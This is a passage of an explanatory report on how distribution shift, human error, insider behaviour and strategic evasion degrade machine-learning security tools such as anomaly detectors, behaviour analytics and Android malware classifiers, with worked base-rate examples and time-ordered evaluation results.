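# Distribution shift and unpredictable human behaviour in AI-based security tools

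## Security tools that learn what is normal

Many organisations protect their computers, networks and buildings with software that has learned from past data what ordinary activity or known attacks look like. The software raises an alert when new activity departs from the ordinary or resembles an attack. This works as long as new activity resembles past activity, but when people change jobs, travel, make mistakes or steal, the software receives data unlike the data it learned from. Any such difference is called distribution shift.

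An accountant at a London firm might sign in at two in the morning from Lisbon, where she has never worked before, and download four hundred files. She may be travelling and working late on a report due that morning, someone in Lisbon may have her password, or she may be about to resign and taking the client records with her. The log would look much the same in all three cases. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, a guide for customers of its cloud-monitoring product, describes separate alerts for activity from an infrequent country, for "impossible travel" (activity in two places too far apart for the time between them) and for an unusual number of downloads. It also lists innocent causes, such as a real trip, a VPN that routes traffic through another country, or backup software that copies files automatically.

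### The families of tool

Malware classifiers sort files into harmful and harmless. *Trident* (2026) describes the common static kind, which examines a program without running it. These classifiers use features such as a Windows program's header, readable text, imported functions and byte sequences. Researchers trained models on features like these as early as 2001, and the training sets have since become very large. *EMBER2024* (2025), for example, supplies features and labels for more than 3.2 million malicious and benign files in six formats.

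Network intrusion detectors examine which machines connect to each other, through which ports, how often and with how much data. Some match this traffic against known attacks, while others flag anything unlike the network's past traffic.

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) tools score users and machines by how far their activity departs from a learned baseline of normal activity. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes comparing each user with their own history, with the whole organisation, and with up to twenty peers that the software picks from shared security groups and mailing lists.

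IT operations teams use similar tools to catch faults. These tools learn the usual range of response times, disk errors or log messages and warn when a value falls outside it. Failing hardware, an attack or a sale that the IT department didn't know about can all cause a sudden load on a server.

Weapon detectors are used at the entrances of schools, stations and public buildings. Camera systems run an image classifier on video to look for the shape of a gun. Walk-through systems measure how a passing person disturbs a magnetic field, and use a classifier to distinguish weapons from laptops, keys and umbrellas. For both types, the behaviour that varies is what people carry and how they carry it.

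The newest family consists of language-model agents for triage, which means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate. An agent reads an alert, queries the logs around it, and either drafts a verdict for a human analyst or closes the alert itself. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates this "downstream" screening from the "upstream" tools that generate the alerts. An agent that only screens alerts therefore cannot catch an attack that triggers no alert.

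### One event from log to action

When the accountant signs in, the cloud service writes a record. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses Office 365 logs of this kind. The records include the account, the operation, the application, the internet address and a text string that identifies the device. Looking up the address gives a country and a region.

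The tool then turns the record into features, which are numbers or yes/no values that it can compare with the baseline. Microsoft's list for its Sentinel product includes whether the user is connecting from a country for the first time (looking back 90 days), whether the device or browser is new to her (30 days), and whether she has performed an unusual burst of similar operations (7 days). If the accountant last worked from Lisbon four months ago, the tool treats Lisbon as new because that visit falls outside the 90-day window.

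Next comes a score. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026), a design for a university's administration system, has about the simplest one possible. Over 30 days the system records each user's login hours, session length, types of action and geographical area. The score of a new session is the fraction of features that fall outside that baseline:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[f_k \notin B_k]$$

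K is the number of features, f_k is the session's value on feature k, and B_k is the user's baseline for that feature. The bracketed term equals 1 when the value lies outside the baseline and 0 otherwise. With four features, the accountant's session is outside her baseline for hour and place, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the session also runs longer than usual, the score is 0.75.

A threshold is the score above which a tool raises an alert or acts. The university design applies several thresholds to a composite risk score. Below 0.35, the system logs the session and updates the baseline. From 0.35, it requires a second proof of identity, and from 0.65, it temporarily locks the account and blocks the address. If the risk score depended only on the session score, one long night would take the accountant from an extra identity check to a locked account a few hours before her deadline.

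Commercial scoring is more elaborate. Sentinel computes a score from 0 to 10 for how unusual a single event is, and another from 0 to 1 for patterns across many events. Microsoft explains that a user's first attempt at a particular cloud operation gets a high event score and a low pattern score because occasional first attempts are common. Administrators can also adjust the threshold for some alerts. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes a sensitivity slider for impossible travel. The low setting suppresses alerts for places and providers already common for the user or the organisation, while the high setting allows them. Since June 2025 Microsoft has been moving these policies to a model that adapts its detection logic automatically, and is phasing out some of the manual controls as a result.

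The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives an organisation's alerts and investigates them. An analyst compares the device and address with known ones and may ask the accountant's manager whether she is abroad. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on such investigations also suggests checking whether her peers usually connect from the same place. For impossible travel, Microsoft calls a large download from a new location a strong indication of compromise, but the accountant is making just such a download to meet her deadline.

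If the analyst concludes that somebody else used the account, the recommended action is to suspend it and reset the password. If the trip was real, the analyst dismisses the alert and can exclude her from the infrequent-country policy, but then a thief who signs in from Lisbon with her password will not trigger that alert either.

### Learning from attacks and learning from normal activity

A malware classifier typically learns from labelled malicious and benign examples, finding the combinations of features that separate them. Its alerts are useful because they indicate a resemblance to something harmful. However, it can miss attacks unlike anything in its training set, and somebody has to keep supplying labels.

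Baseline tools learn from ordinary activity and flag what is rare. They need no examples of attacks, so in principle they can catch a method nobody has used before. But rarity is a weak sign of harm. For example, the first login from Lisbon to an accountant's account is equally rare whether the accountant or a thief makes it.

Learning what is normal also requires training data that contains only normal activity. Shah and colleagues built their profiles from one month of logins, ending a month before the first detected compromise, and assumed that no attacker was in the account during that month of logins. If one had been, the attacker's country and device would have entered the profile as the user's own. Their method attributes a login to the attacker if it comes from a new country on any device, or from a new region of a familiar country on a new device. They based this rule on the stated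 assumption that most employees travel abroad less often than within their own country. The rule is reasonable for sorting events in accounts already known to be compromised, which was their purpose, but as a live alarm it would often raise false alarms at a firm with many travelling staff.

Some tools on the market use fixed rules instead of learning what is normal. *Trackly* (2026), one such monitoring platform, flags a pair of logins when travelling between them would require a speed above 1,000 km/h; the university design uses a threshold of 900 km/h. London and Lisbon are about 1,600 km apart, so logins from the two cities an hour apart would break both rules. Microsoft explains that this can happen innocently when a phone stays connected to company email through the corporate network while its owner travels, then reconnects at the destination. Fixed rules need no training data, but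 they are still based on assumptions about normal behaviour, which can also become outdated.

Most baseline tools begin with a learning period. Microsoft's lasts seven days for many alerts, and a new user's new locations trigger nothing during that time. The period is 21 to 45 days for unusual access to sensitive files and at least five days for unfamiliar sign-ins, where users also return to learning mode after a long absence. The tools therefore have the least information about new starters and people returning from leave.

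### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool examines 100,000 sign-ins, of which 100 are attacks. The numbers are invented.

| | Tool raises an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sign-ins | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the tool flags. In this example it is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless events that the tool flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and detection rate D, or 2PD/(P + D). It is about 0.15 here because a harmonic mean is closer to the lower value than to the higher one.

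Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of attacks among all the events a tool examines, is only 0.1% in the table. If attacks were ten times as common, the same tool would still catch 90% of them and flag 1% of harmless sign-ins, but its precision would rise to about 48% and its F1 to 0.62. Testing a detector on data with an unusually high share of attacks therefore overstates the precision customers should expect. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem for security alerts as the base-rate fallacy.

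Published false positive rates are hard to compare because their denominators and labels can differ. Ndichu and colleagues define the rate for triage as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst judged malicious, which excludes the millions of harmless events that never caused an alert. Microsoft distinguishes a false positive from a "benign true positive", an alert on activity that was suspicious but authorised. In its guidance, an infrequent-country alert triggered by a traveller is a benign true positive, but an impossible-travel alert triggered by a traveller is a false positive, so the same trip can improve or worsen a tool's record depending on which alert it triggers.

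### Three sources of unpredictable behaviour

Most departures from a baseline are probably harmless. An employee changes jobs within a firm and opens folders she never needed before. A department installs new software that accesses thousands of files overnight. Staff begin to work from home, and logins arrive from hundreds of household connections at odd hours. In each case, the old baseline no longer describes normal behaviour.

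Error is the second source. Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, use the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips, where a person has the right plan but carries it out incorrectly, and mistakes, where a person carries out the plan as intended but the plan is wrong. An accountant who mistypes an address and sends a client file to a competitor has made a slip. She makes a mistake if she uploads the file to a private storage account because she believes the firm allows this. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), adds negligence, where people know the rules but ignore them, for instance by putting off security updates. Negligence involves a choice, but CISA counts it as unintentional because the person does not mean to do harm.

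Insiders and outsiders may also act deliberately. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, is careless with it or is tricked into misusing it. An outsider has no legitimate access, even when using a stolen or borrowed password. The difference matters for baseline tools because an insider who steals files she handles every day may hardly depart from her own baseline, while an outsider with her password has to imitate habits he may know little about. He can, however, choose a connection near her home.

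Other sources use "insider" more loosely. CISA includes anyone who has or had authorised access, so former employees count. Homoliak and colleagues report a widely used division of malicious insiders into "traitors", who act under their own credentials, and "masqueraders", who act under someone else's. By the definition above, many masqueraders are outsiders. A paper on "insider detection" may therefore have tested for either group, so it is useful to check which.

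One incident can also have several sources. An employee may click a link in a fraudulent email by mistake, and an outsider then uses her account deliberately. CISA also describes collusion, in which criminals recruit somebody inside. Rex Booth, security chief at the software vendor SailPoint, said in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that malice and simple mistakes are very hard to tell apart when the credentials are legitimate. His company sells products for this problem, but the point holds for anyone who has only the log to go on. He would also count AI agents working inside a company as insiders. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026 to cover remote work, AI and staff who leave on bad terms.

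### What kinds of evidence exist

Theoretical arguments, such as base-rate calculations, show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a given workplace meets them. Benchmark experiments run a detector on recorded or simulated data with a label for every event, so they are the best way to count missed attacks, provided the labels are right and the data resemble real work.

In controlled trials, people judge the same cases with and without a machine's verdict, or with right and wrong verdicts. These trials can isolate automation bias, the tendency to accept the verdict with too little checking, but they often use short sessions where nothing is at stake. Studies of tools in use involve real staff and real base rates. They measure precision better than detection rate, because they can't count attacks that nobody noticed.

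Ndichu and colleagues grade studies of alert screening in three tiers: production and field evidence at the top, then public benchmarks and realistic simulations, then small or synthetic tests. Within the top tier, they separate peer-reviewed interventions with working analysts from vendors' reports and preprints. Few of the 87 core studies in their survey reach that tier, so most claims about these tools rest on benchmarks.

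Researchers can use interviews and surveys to learn why an analyst switches off a rule or stops reading a category of alert, which logs don't record. The answers also include what people believe about error rates, and those beliefs may be wrong. Case reports reconstruct a single failure step by step, often from documents that researchers never get. They show how a failure can happen but not how often, because people seldom write reports about attacks that a tool stopped.

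## Why a change in behaviour raises false alarms and hides attacks

Let x stand for what a tool observes about an event, such as the hour, the country and the number of files, and let y stand for the truth about it, malicious or harmless. A joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. The tool learns from a sample of one such distribution and then meets data from another. How it fails depends on which part of the distribution has changed, and there are two ways to split it into parts:

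$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

P(x) is how often each observation occurs. A detector tries to estimate P(y|x), the probability that an event is malicious given what the tool observed. P(y) is the base rate of attacks, and P(x|y) is how often each observation occurs among malicious or harmless events.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose 2% of a firm's logins come from abroad, and one foreign login in 2,000 is a thief's. The firm then hires more travelling salespeople, and the foreign share rises to 8%. If each trip carries the same risk of a stolen password, one foreign login in 2,000 is still a thief's. The tool's estimates remain correct, but it raises four times as many alerts about travel. If the number of thefts does not grow with travel, only one foreign login in 8,000 is a thief's,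 so P(y|x) has changed as well. Pure covariate shift is therefore probably rarer in staff activity than textbook examples suggest.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, criminals might send staff a wave of fraudulent emails and take over ten times as many accounts as before, but behave just like earlier thieves once inside. As in the earlier sign-in example, precision rises while the detection rate and the false alarm rate stay the same.

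Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in P(y|x), so the same observation now calls for a different label. Suppose a firm lets staff copy files to private storage until June and then bans it. If people keep copying at the same rate, the logs look the same as in May, but each copy is now careless misuse. A test that only compares new logs with old ones would miss the change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting this kind of change typically requires labelled data, so somebody has to investigate the copies.

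Researchers disagree about these terms. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed half a dozen names for the general phenomenon, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift, since several require P(y|x) to stay constant and one requires it to change. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference and "concept shift" for a change in the relationship between observation and label.

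Researchers still use "concept drift" in different senses. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, a paper on malware detection, explain that security researchers commonly apply the term to all three kinds of shift, partly because they can rarely tell them apart from a finite sample. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* also uses it for any change in the joint distribution, but distinguishes "virtual" drift in P(x) from "real" drift in P(y|x). Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, reserve it for a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, and use "data drift" where only the frequency of familiar behaviour changes. A paper that reports concept drift in a company's network may therefore have found that attacks look different, or only that staff make more video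 calls. "Distribution shift" is the safer term for any of these changes because it does not imply a change of meaning.

### One tool before and after a change of habits

In this invented example, a behaviour analytics tool gives each user one score per day, and a higher score means a more unusual day. It scores 10,000 user-days, of which 5 are malicious. Scores on harmless days follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores on malicious days follow N(3.6,1). The tool raises an alert when a score exceeds 2.33.

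About 1% of a standard bell curve lies above the threshold of 2.33, so the 9,995 harmless days produce about 99 false alarms. The threshold is 1.27 below the mean of the malicious curve, so about 90% of that curve lies above the threshold and the tool catches 4.5 of the 5 malicious days on average. Precision is therefore 4.5 out of roughly 103 alerts, or about 4%.

Then the staff change how they work. Some start earlier, others work from home, and a new project makes people open folders they had never opened. Everyone's harmless days now look slightly more unusual, and the mean score for those days rises from 0 to 0.6.

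| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Malicious days caught, of 5 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.33 | 99 (1%) | 4.5 (90%) | 4.3% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.6 | 2.33 | 418 (4.2%) | 4.5 (90%) | 1.1% |
| The team raises the threshold | 2.93 | 99 (1%) | 3.7 (75%) | 3.6% |
| Malicious scores also rise by 0.6 | 2.93 | 99 (1%) | 4.5 (90%) | 4.3% |

A shift of 0.6 is small, and most harmless days score much as they did before. False alarms still quadruple because they come from the thin upper end of the curve, where a small shift greatly increases the area above the threshold in proportion to its original size. The effect is stronger at stricter settings. With a starting threshold of 3.09, which gives a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the same change of habits would have multiplied the team's false alarms by more than six.

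The team now has about 420 alerts to read, up from about 100. If it raises the threshold to 2.93, the false alarm rate returns to 1%, but the detection rate falls from 90% to 75%. The thieves have not changed their behaviour, but their activity on some days, which would have raised an alert before the staff changed their habits, now falls below the higher threshold.

The same example shows that the kinds of shift are hard to separate. Only the curve for harmless days moved, but the chance that a day with a score of exactly 3 was malicious fell from 3.6% to 0.7%, because many more harmless days now reach that score. By the strict definition this is concept drift, although no attacker, rule or policy has changed.

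The team usually sees only that alerts have jumped from about 103 to about 422. If it knew how far the harmless curve had moved, it could recalculate what each score means. But about 364 malicious days among the 10,000 would produce the same jump with no change in staff habits. Plotting every score would help, because attacks add to the upper end of the curve while new habits move the whole curve. This comparison assumes that attacks still score as they used to. Tasche (2023) notes more generally that unlabelled data cannot distinguish between joint distributions that produce the same P(x), so an analyst has to assume something about what stayed constant. In practice, the team has to investigate a sample of the alerts.

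### If the malicious scores move too

The first three rows of the table assume that malicious scores stay the same. This is reasonable for an outsider who uses a stolen password from his own machine at his own hours, because his score depends little on what the staff are doing.

An insider's malicious day is more like an ordinary day with a theft added. If his ordinary work has become more unusual along with everyone else's, his malicious days may also score 0.6 higher. If they do, raising the threshold to 2.93 restores the original performance exactly, as the last row of the table shows. At a given false alarm rate, the detection rate depends on the gap between the two curves, which stays at 3.6 if both move together.

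The gap between harmless and malicious scores can also narrow because malicious scores fall. Suppose the tool relearns its baseline after the change, which brings the mean harmless score back to 0. If the new baseline includes night work, a thief's login at two in the morning looks less unusual, and his mean score might fall to 3.0. At a threshold of 2.33, the tool then catches 75% of malicious days, the same share as after the team raised the threshold.

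In malware detection, drift seems to occur mostly in malicious files. Alam and colleagues report that it affects these more than benign files. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites an earlier study of Android malware by Chow and colleagues in which benign samples had very little effect on performance. Staff activity may well be different, since a firm can change the working hours of its whole workforce in a week. The malware findings therefore can't be applied to behaviour analytics without separate evidence.

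### The base-rate argument

Even before anyone changes their habits, 96 of every 100 alerts in the example are false. This is the problem that Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analysed for security alerts. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm indicates an intrusion, which is precision under another name:

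$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records make one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and the probability that an event is an intrusion, P(I), is 0.00002. The denominator of the precision formula multiplies the false alarm rate by almost 1 and the detection rate by 0.00002, so false alarms dominate the result. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the security officer gets 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

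The conclusion follows from the formula, so any dispute has to be about the inputs. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. He also assumed that an officer could work with a tool if about half of its alarms were real. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a tool even if only about half of its alarms were false.

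In the worked example, raising the threshold to about 3.45 would make half of the alerts real, but the tool would then catch only 56% of malicious days. At that threshold, the 0.6 rise in harmless scores would also multiply false alarms by nearly eight and cut precision from 50% to about 11%. When attacks are rare, the team has to set a high threshold to keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones, and a change in habits multiplies false alarms most at high thresholds.

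The argument is weaker when one intruder leaves many traces. Axelsson acknowledged that someone using another person's account might affect far more records than he had assumed, and that a better analysis would use different units of analysis for different attacks. If one thief is responsible for all five malicious days in the example, the team needs to catch him only once. If the days were independent, a tool with a 75% chance of catching each one would miss all five in only about one in a thousand cases. They are unlikely to be independent, because methods that score low on Monday will probably score low on Tuesday too. Still, a tool's detection rate per day can make it look worse than its rate per incident.

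Teams also have options between investigating every alert and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes the base-rate problem as given and analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal. Combining alerts with other evidence raises the base rate among the cases that reach a person, and the base rate is the only term in the formula that the detector itself cannot improve. This delays the response, so a thief who needs only one evening may be gone before anyone investigates.

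Axelsson also compared his requirements with published tests. The anomaly detectors, or baseline tools, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched known attacks came close to the target, but in the largest evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. Their false alarm rates hardly rose, and he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A benchmark built this way cannot show what happens when staff change their habits.

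### Unusual activity is not necessarily malicious

The base-rate argument applies to any detector of rare events, but Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) gives an argument specific to machine learning. They asked why network operators used so few of the many anomaly detectors that researchers had published. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A program that reads handwritten digits works in a closed world, since every input is one of ten digits and the training data contain thousands of each. Network activity has no fixed list of categories, because new harmless programs, devices and habits keep appearing, along with new attacks.

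Anomaly detection in such a setting assumes that the training data covers normal activity well enough and that departures from it usually indicate harm. Sommer and Paxson doubted both assumptions. Network traffic varies enormously even within one organisation, and an operator who learns only that some traffic is unusual still has to work out what it means, a problem they called a semantic gap.

The worked example supports part of this argument. After the change of habits, the tool flags 418 harmless days that really are unusual by the old standard, so measuring unusualness better would not remove those alerts. The team needs to know why those days differ from the past, and it cannot learn this from the score.

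Unusual behaviour is still useful evidence. In the example, a day above the threshold is about 87 times as likely to be malicious as a day picked at random, and after the change of habits it is still about 21 times as likely. It is therefore reasonable to use the score to choose which days a person looks at first, but a high score is a poor reason for locking someone's account.

The objection is also weaker for detectors with a narrower scope. Sommer and Paxson themselves recommended choosing a specific kind of attack and explaining why particular features should reveal it. For example, an alert for an account that has contacted every machine on the network within a minute covers far fewer innocent events than an alert for an accountant who is behaving strangely, and there is a clear reason to worry about it. However, a narrow detector is less able to catch a wholly new method.

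### People react to the detector

People who know about a detector may act differently because of it, whereas both arguments so far treat behaviour as independent of the tool. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that finds that pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school selects pupils by the number of books, parents can fill an attic with unread ones, and the number no longer predicts how well pupils will do.

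They model this as a game with two moves. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant, who starts with features x, may then change them to y at a cost c(x, y). He chooses the features that give him the best result after costs:

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{y}\;\big[f(y)-c(x,y)\big]$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance gains him 2, so he changes his features only if this costs less than 2.

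In the worked example, acceptance means a day without an alert. Suppose a thief can lower his score by copying fewer files or working at ordinary hours, and loses 2 in time and loot for each point. If his day would have scored 3.0, he loses 1.34 by getting down to the threshold of 2.33, which is worth it. If it would have scored 3.6, he would lose 2.54, so he risks the alert instead. Every malicious day that would have scored between 2.33 and 3.33 therefore raises no alert, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 61%, even though the staff's behaviour has not changed.

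This is also concept drift in the strict sense, because more of the days just below the threshold are now malicious. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) similarly describes the classical model as one in which features change while the true label stays fixed.

Jury can anticipate the move and lower the threshold to 1.33. Thieves whose days would have scored above 2.33 then no longer find evasion worthwhile, and the detection rate returns to 90%. But about 820 harmless user-days score between 1.33 and 2.33. Those employees must either make their work look more ordinary or trigger alerts, and if none of them adjusts, false alarms rise from 99 to about 917. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this problem in general. When an institution tightens its rule against gaming, honest people may have to meet a stricter standard, and the paper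 calls their cost of meeting it the social burden.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 real reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a low cost to changes such as adding words and a higher cost to changes such as removing a link, which a spammer may need to make money. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when the spammers did only a little gaming. However, the researchers simulated the gaming and described their cost values as rather arbitrary. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when spammers respond roughly as the model predicts, but not how many spammers respond that way.

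A broader theory covers any model whose use changes the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which lead drivers to choose other roads. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the resulting data distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, so each new version of a detector can produce a new distribution. Innocent staff also contribute to the shift. If a tool locks accounts that download many files at night, an accountant with a deadline may download everything in the afternoon, which changes the afternoon baseline.

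Some reactions help the defender. A thief who halves his downloads to avoid an alert also steals more slowly. An employee who stops sending files to a private account because it triggers alerts has become less of a risk, so both the features x and the outcome y have changed. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* extends the classical model to cases like this, where people improve the outcome when they change their features.

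The strategic argument applies only if people know, or can guess, how the detector works. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) states that people can only respond to a rule they can anticipate. An outsider who has just entered a network may know nothing about its thresholds, while an insider may have heard for years which colleagues got a call from security and why. Secrecy helps, but Hardt and colleagues argue that it is not a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions.

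Not everyone reacts, either. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) cites models in which some people are not strategic. If only half the thieves in the example adjust their behaviour, the detection rate is about 75% instead of 61%.

An attacker can also manipulate the baseline. Axelsson mentioned that an intruder might train a system to classify his activity as normal. In the university design described earlier, the tool updates a user's baseline after each low-risk session, so someone who downloads slightly more every week might stay below every threshold as the baseline rises. This takes patience and continued access, both of which are easier for an insider.

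### When attacks are clumsy and repetitive

A practitioner might reply that few attackers resemble Contestant. Many use ready-made tools, repeat whatever worked last time and don't try to look like an employee. Axelsson's list of threats begins with attackers who run prepacked scripts. Kalný and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues that found no significant drift within the few malware families it examined, although it covered only features visible without running the program.

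If attacks are obvious enough, a change in staff habits does little harm to detection. Suppose malicious days in the example scored around 6 instead of 3.6. The team could set the threshold at 4 and catch about 98% of them. Even after harmless scores rose by 0.6, the team would get only 3 or 4 false alarms in 10,000 user-days, and more than half of its alerts would be real. Malicious days would still be rare, but their scores would be far enough above the harmless ones to overcome the base-rate problem.

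A classifier that has learned from earlier cases can recognise an attack that always looks the same, even if a baseline tool gives it a low score, for example because it consists of a few ordinary-looking logins. The defender then depends on the next attacker using the same method rather than on the attack looking unusual.

Some attack behaviour recurs because the attack can't work without it. Michel and colleagues note that attackers can alter their traffic only in ways that still let the attack achieve its purpose. Someone who scans a network for weak machines has to contact many machines, even if they disguise everything else. In the framework of Hardt and colleagues, such features are hard to change, so they should keep indicating an attack for longer than login times or file names do. But Michel and colleagues also state, citing earlier work, that attackers change their tactics because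 security teams track them. The two claims are compatible if attackers mainly change what is easy to change.

The reply therefore applies best to outsiders who attack many organisations with the same tools, gain little from any single victim and cannot see why an attempt failed. Adapting to one firm's detector is rarely worth the effort for them. The reply applies poorly to an employee who knows the controls and needs only files that she opens every day.

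The impression that most attacks are clumsy may be wrong, because clumsy attacks are easier to notice. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where a bank cannot learn from applicants it turned away because it never sees whether they would have repaid. A security team has the opposite gap in its records, since it investigates the events its tools flagged and seldom learns about the ones they passed. If it trains the next detector on the attacks it caught, the training data will also lack the careful attacks.

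## Malware and network detectors tested on later or different data

The example in the previous section used invented scores. To measure the loss in a real detector, researchers train it on data from one period or setting and test it on data from another. They also run an ordinary test, shuffling all the data together and holding some back for testing. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the loss caused by the shift.

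Researchers often test malware detectors with ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the files, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has served as the test set. If the files span three years, the training data will include files newer than some of those in the test set. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a shuffled training set probably contains a relative of almost every malicious file in the test set. A detector in real use can't be trained on families that have not yet appeared.

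### Time-ordered tests of Android malware detectors

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) compared cross-validation with testing on later apps. They tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin uses features extracted from an app's code without running it, while MaMaDroid models which functions in the app call which others. In cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Part of the fall may come from the smaller training set, which covered one year of apps, while cross-validation trained on nine-tenths of the apps from all three years.

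They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates. If the malicious apps are all older, a detector can score well by recognising old apps, because any function that Android introduced later looks like a sign of innocence.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

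Breaking the third rule can hide almost all of the problem. After training on data that was 90% malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. This is the base-rate effect from the earlier sign-in example.

A single score for two years also hides when the decline happened. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore scored each month separately and summarised the months in a measure they called area under time (AUT):

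$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}+\frac{m_2+m_3}{2}+\cdots+\frac{m_{N-1}+m_N}{2}\right)$$

m_k is the detector's score in the k-th test month, on a measure such as F1, and N is the number of months. The formula averages each month's score with the next month's, then averages the results, so a detector that is perfect every month gets 1. If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months, the averages for consecutive months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the AUT is 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every month gets the same AUT. The first detector is the better choice for a team that retrains monthly, but a team that cannot retrain may be better off with the second.

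In the experiment, the AUT for F1 over 24 months was 0.64 for a deep neural network that used Drebin's features, 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, although Drebin was ahead of the network for the first few months. MaMaDroid came last despite having the best published F1 of the three, up to 0.99, which its developers had obtained by cross-validation on data that was 86% malware.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps and training on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 to 2018. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 in cross-validation to 0.47, and the neural network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The network had seemed to hold up better than Drebin over two years, but it did worse over four. The longer period may not be the only reason, because the researchers also reduced the number of features, but the reversal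 makes it hard to claim that deep learning generally holds up better over time.

They also tested detectors for Windows programs and PDF files, and described the drift in these as less pronounced. The Android figures are probably close to a worst case among common file types, so it would be wrong to quote them as the rate at which malware detectors in general lose accuracy.

### Which features aged fastest

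Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, studied why some detectors age faster than others. They compared seven standard learning algorithms and two large language models on two datasets. KronoDroid covers 2008 to 2020 and contains about 78,000 apps run on real phones, plus a smaller set run on an emulator (software that imitates a phone). Troid contains about 5,000 apps from the Google Play Store between 2019 and 2023.

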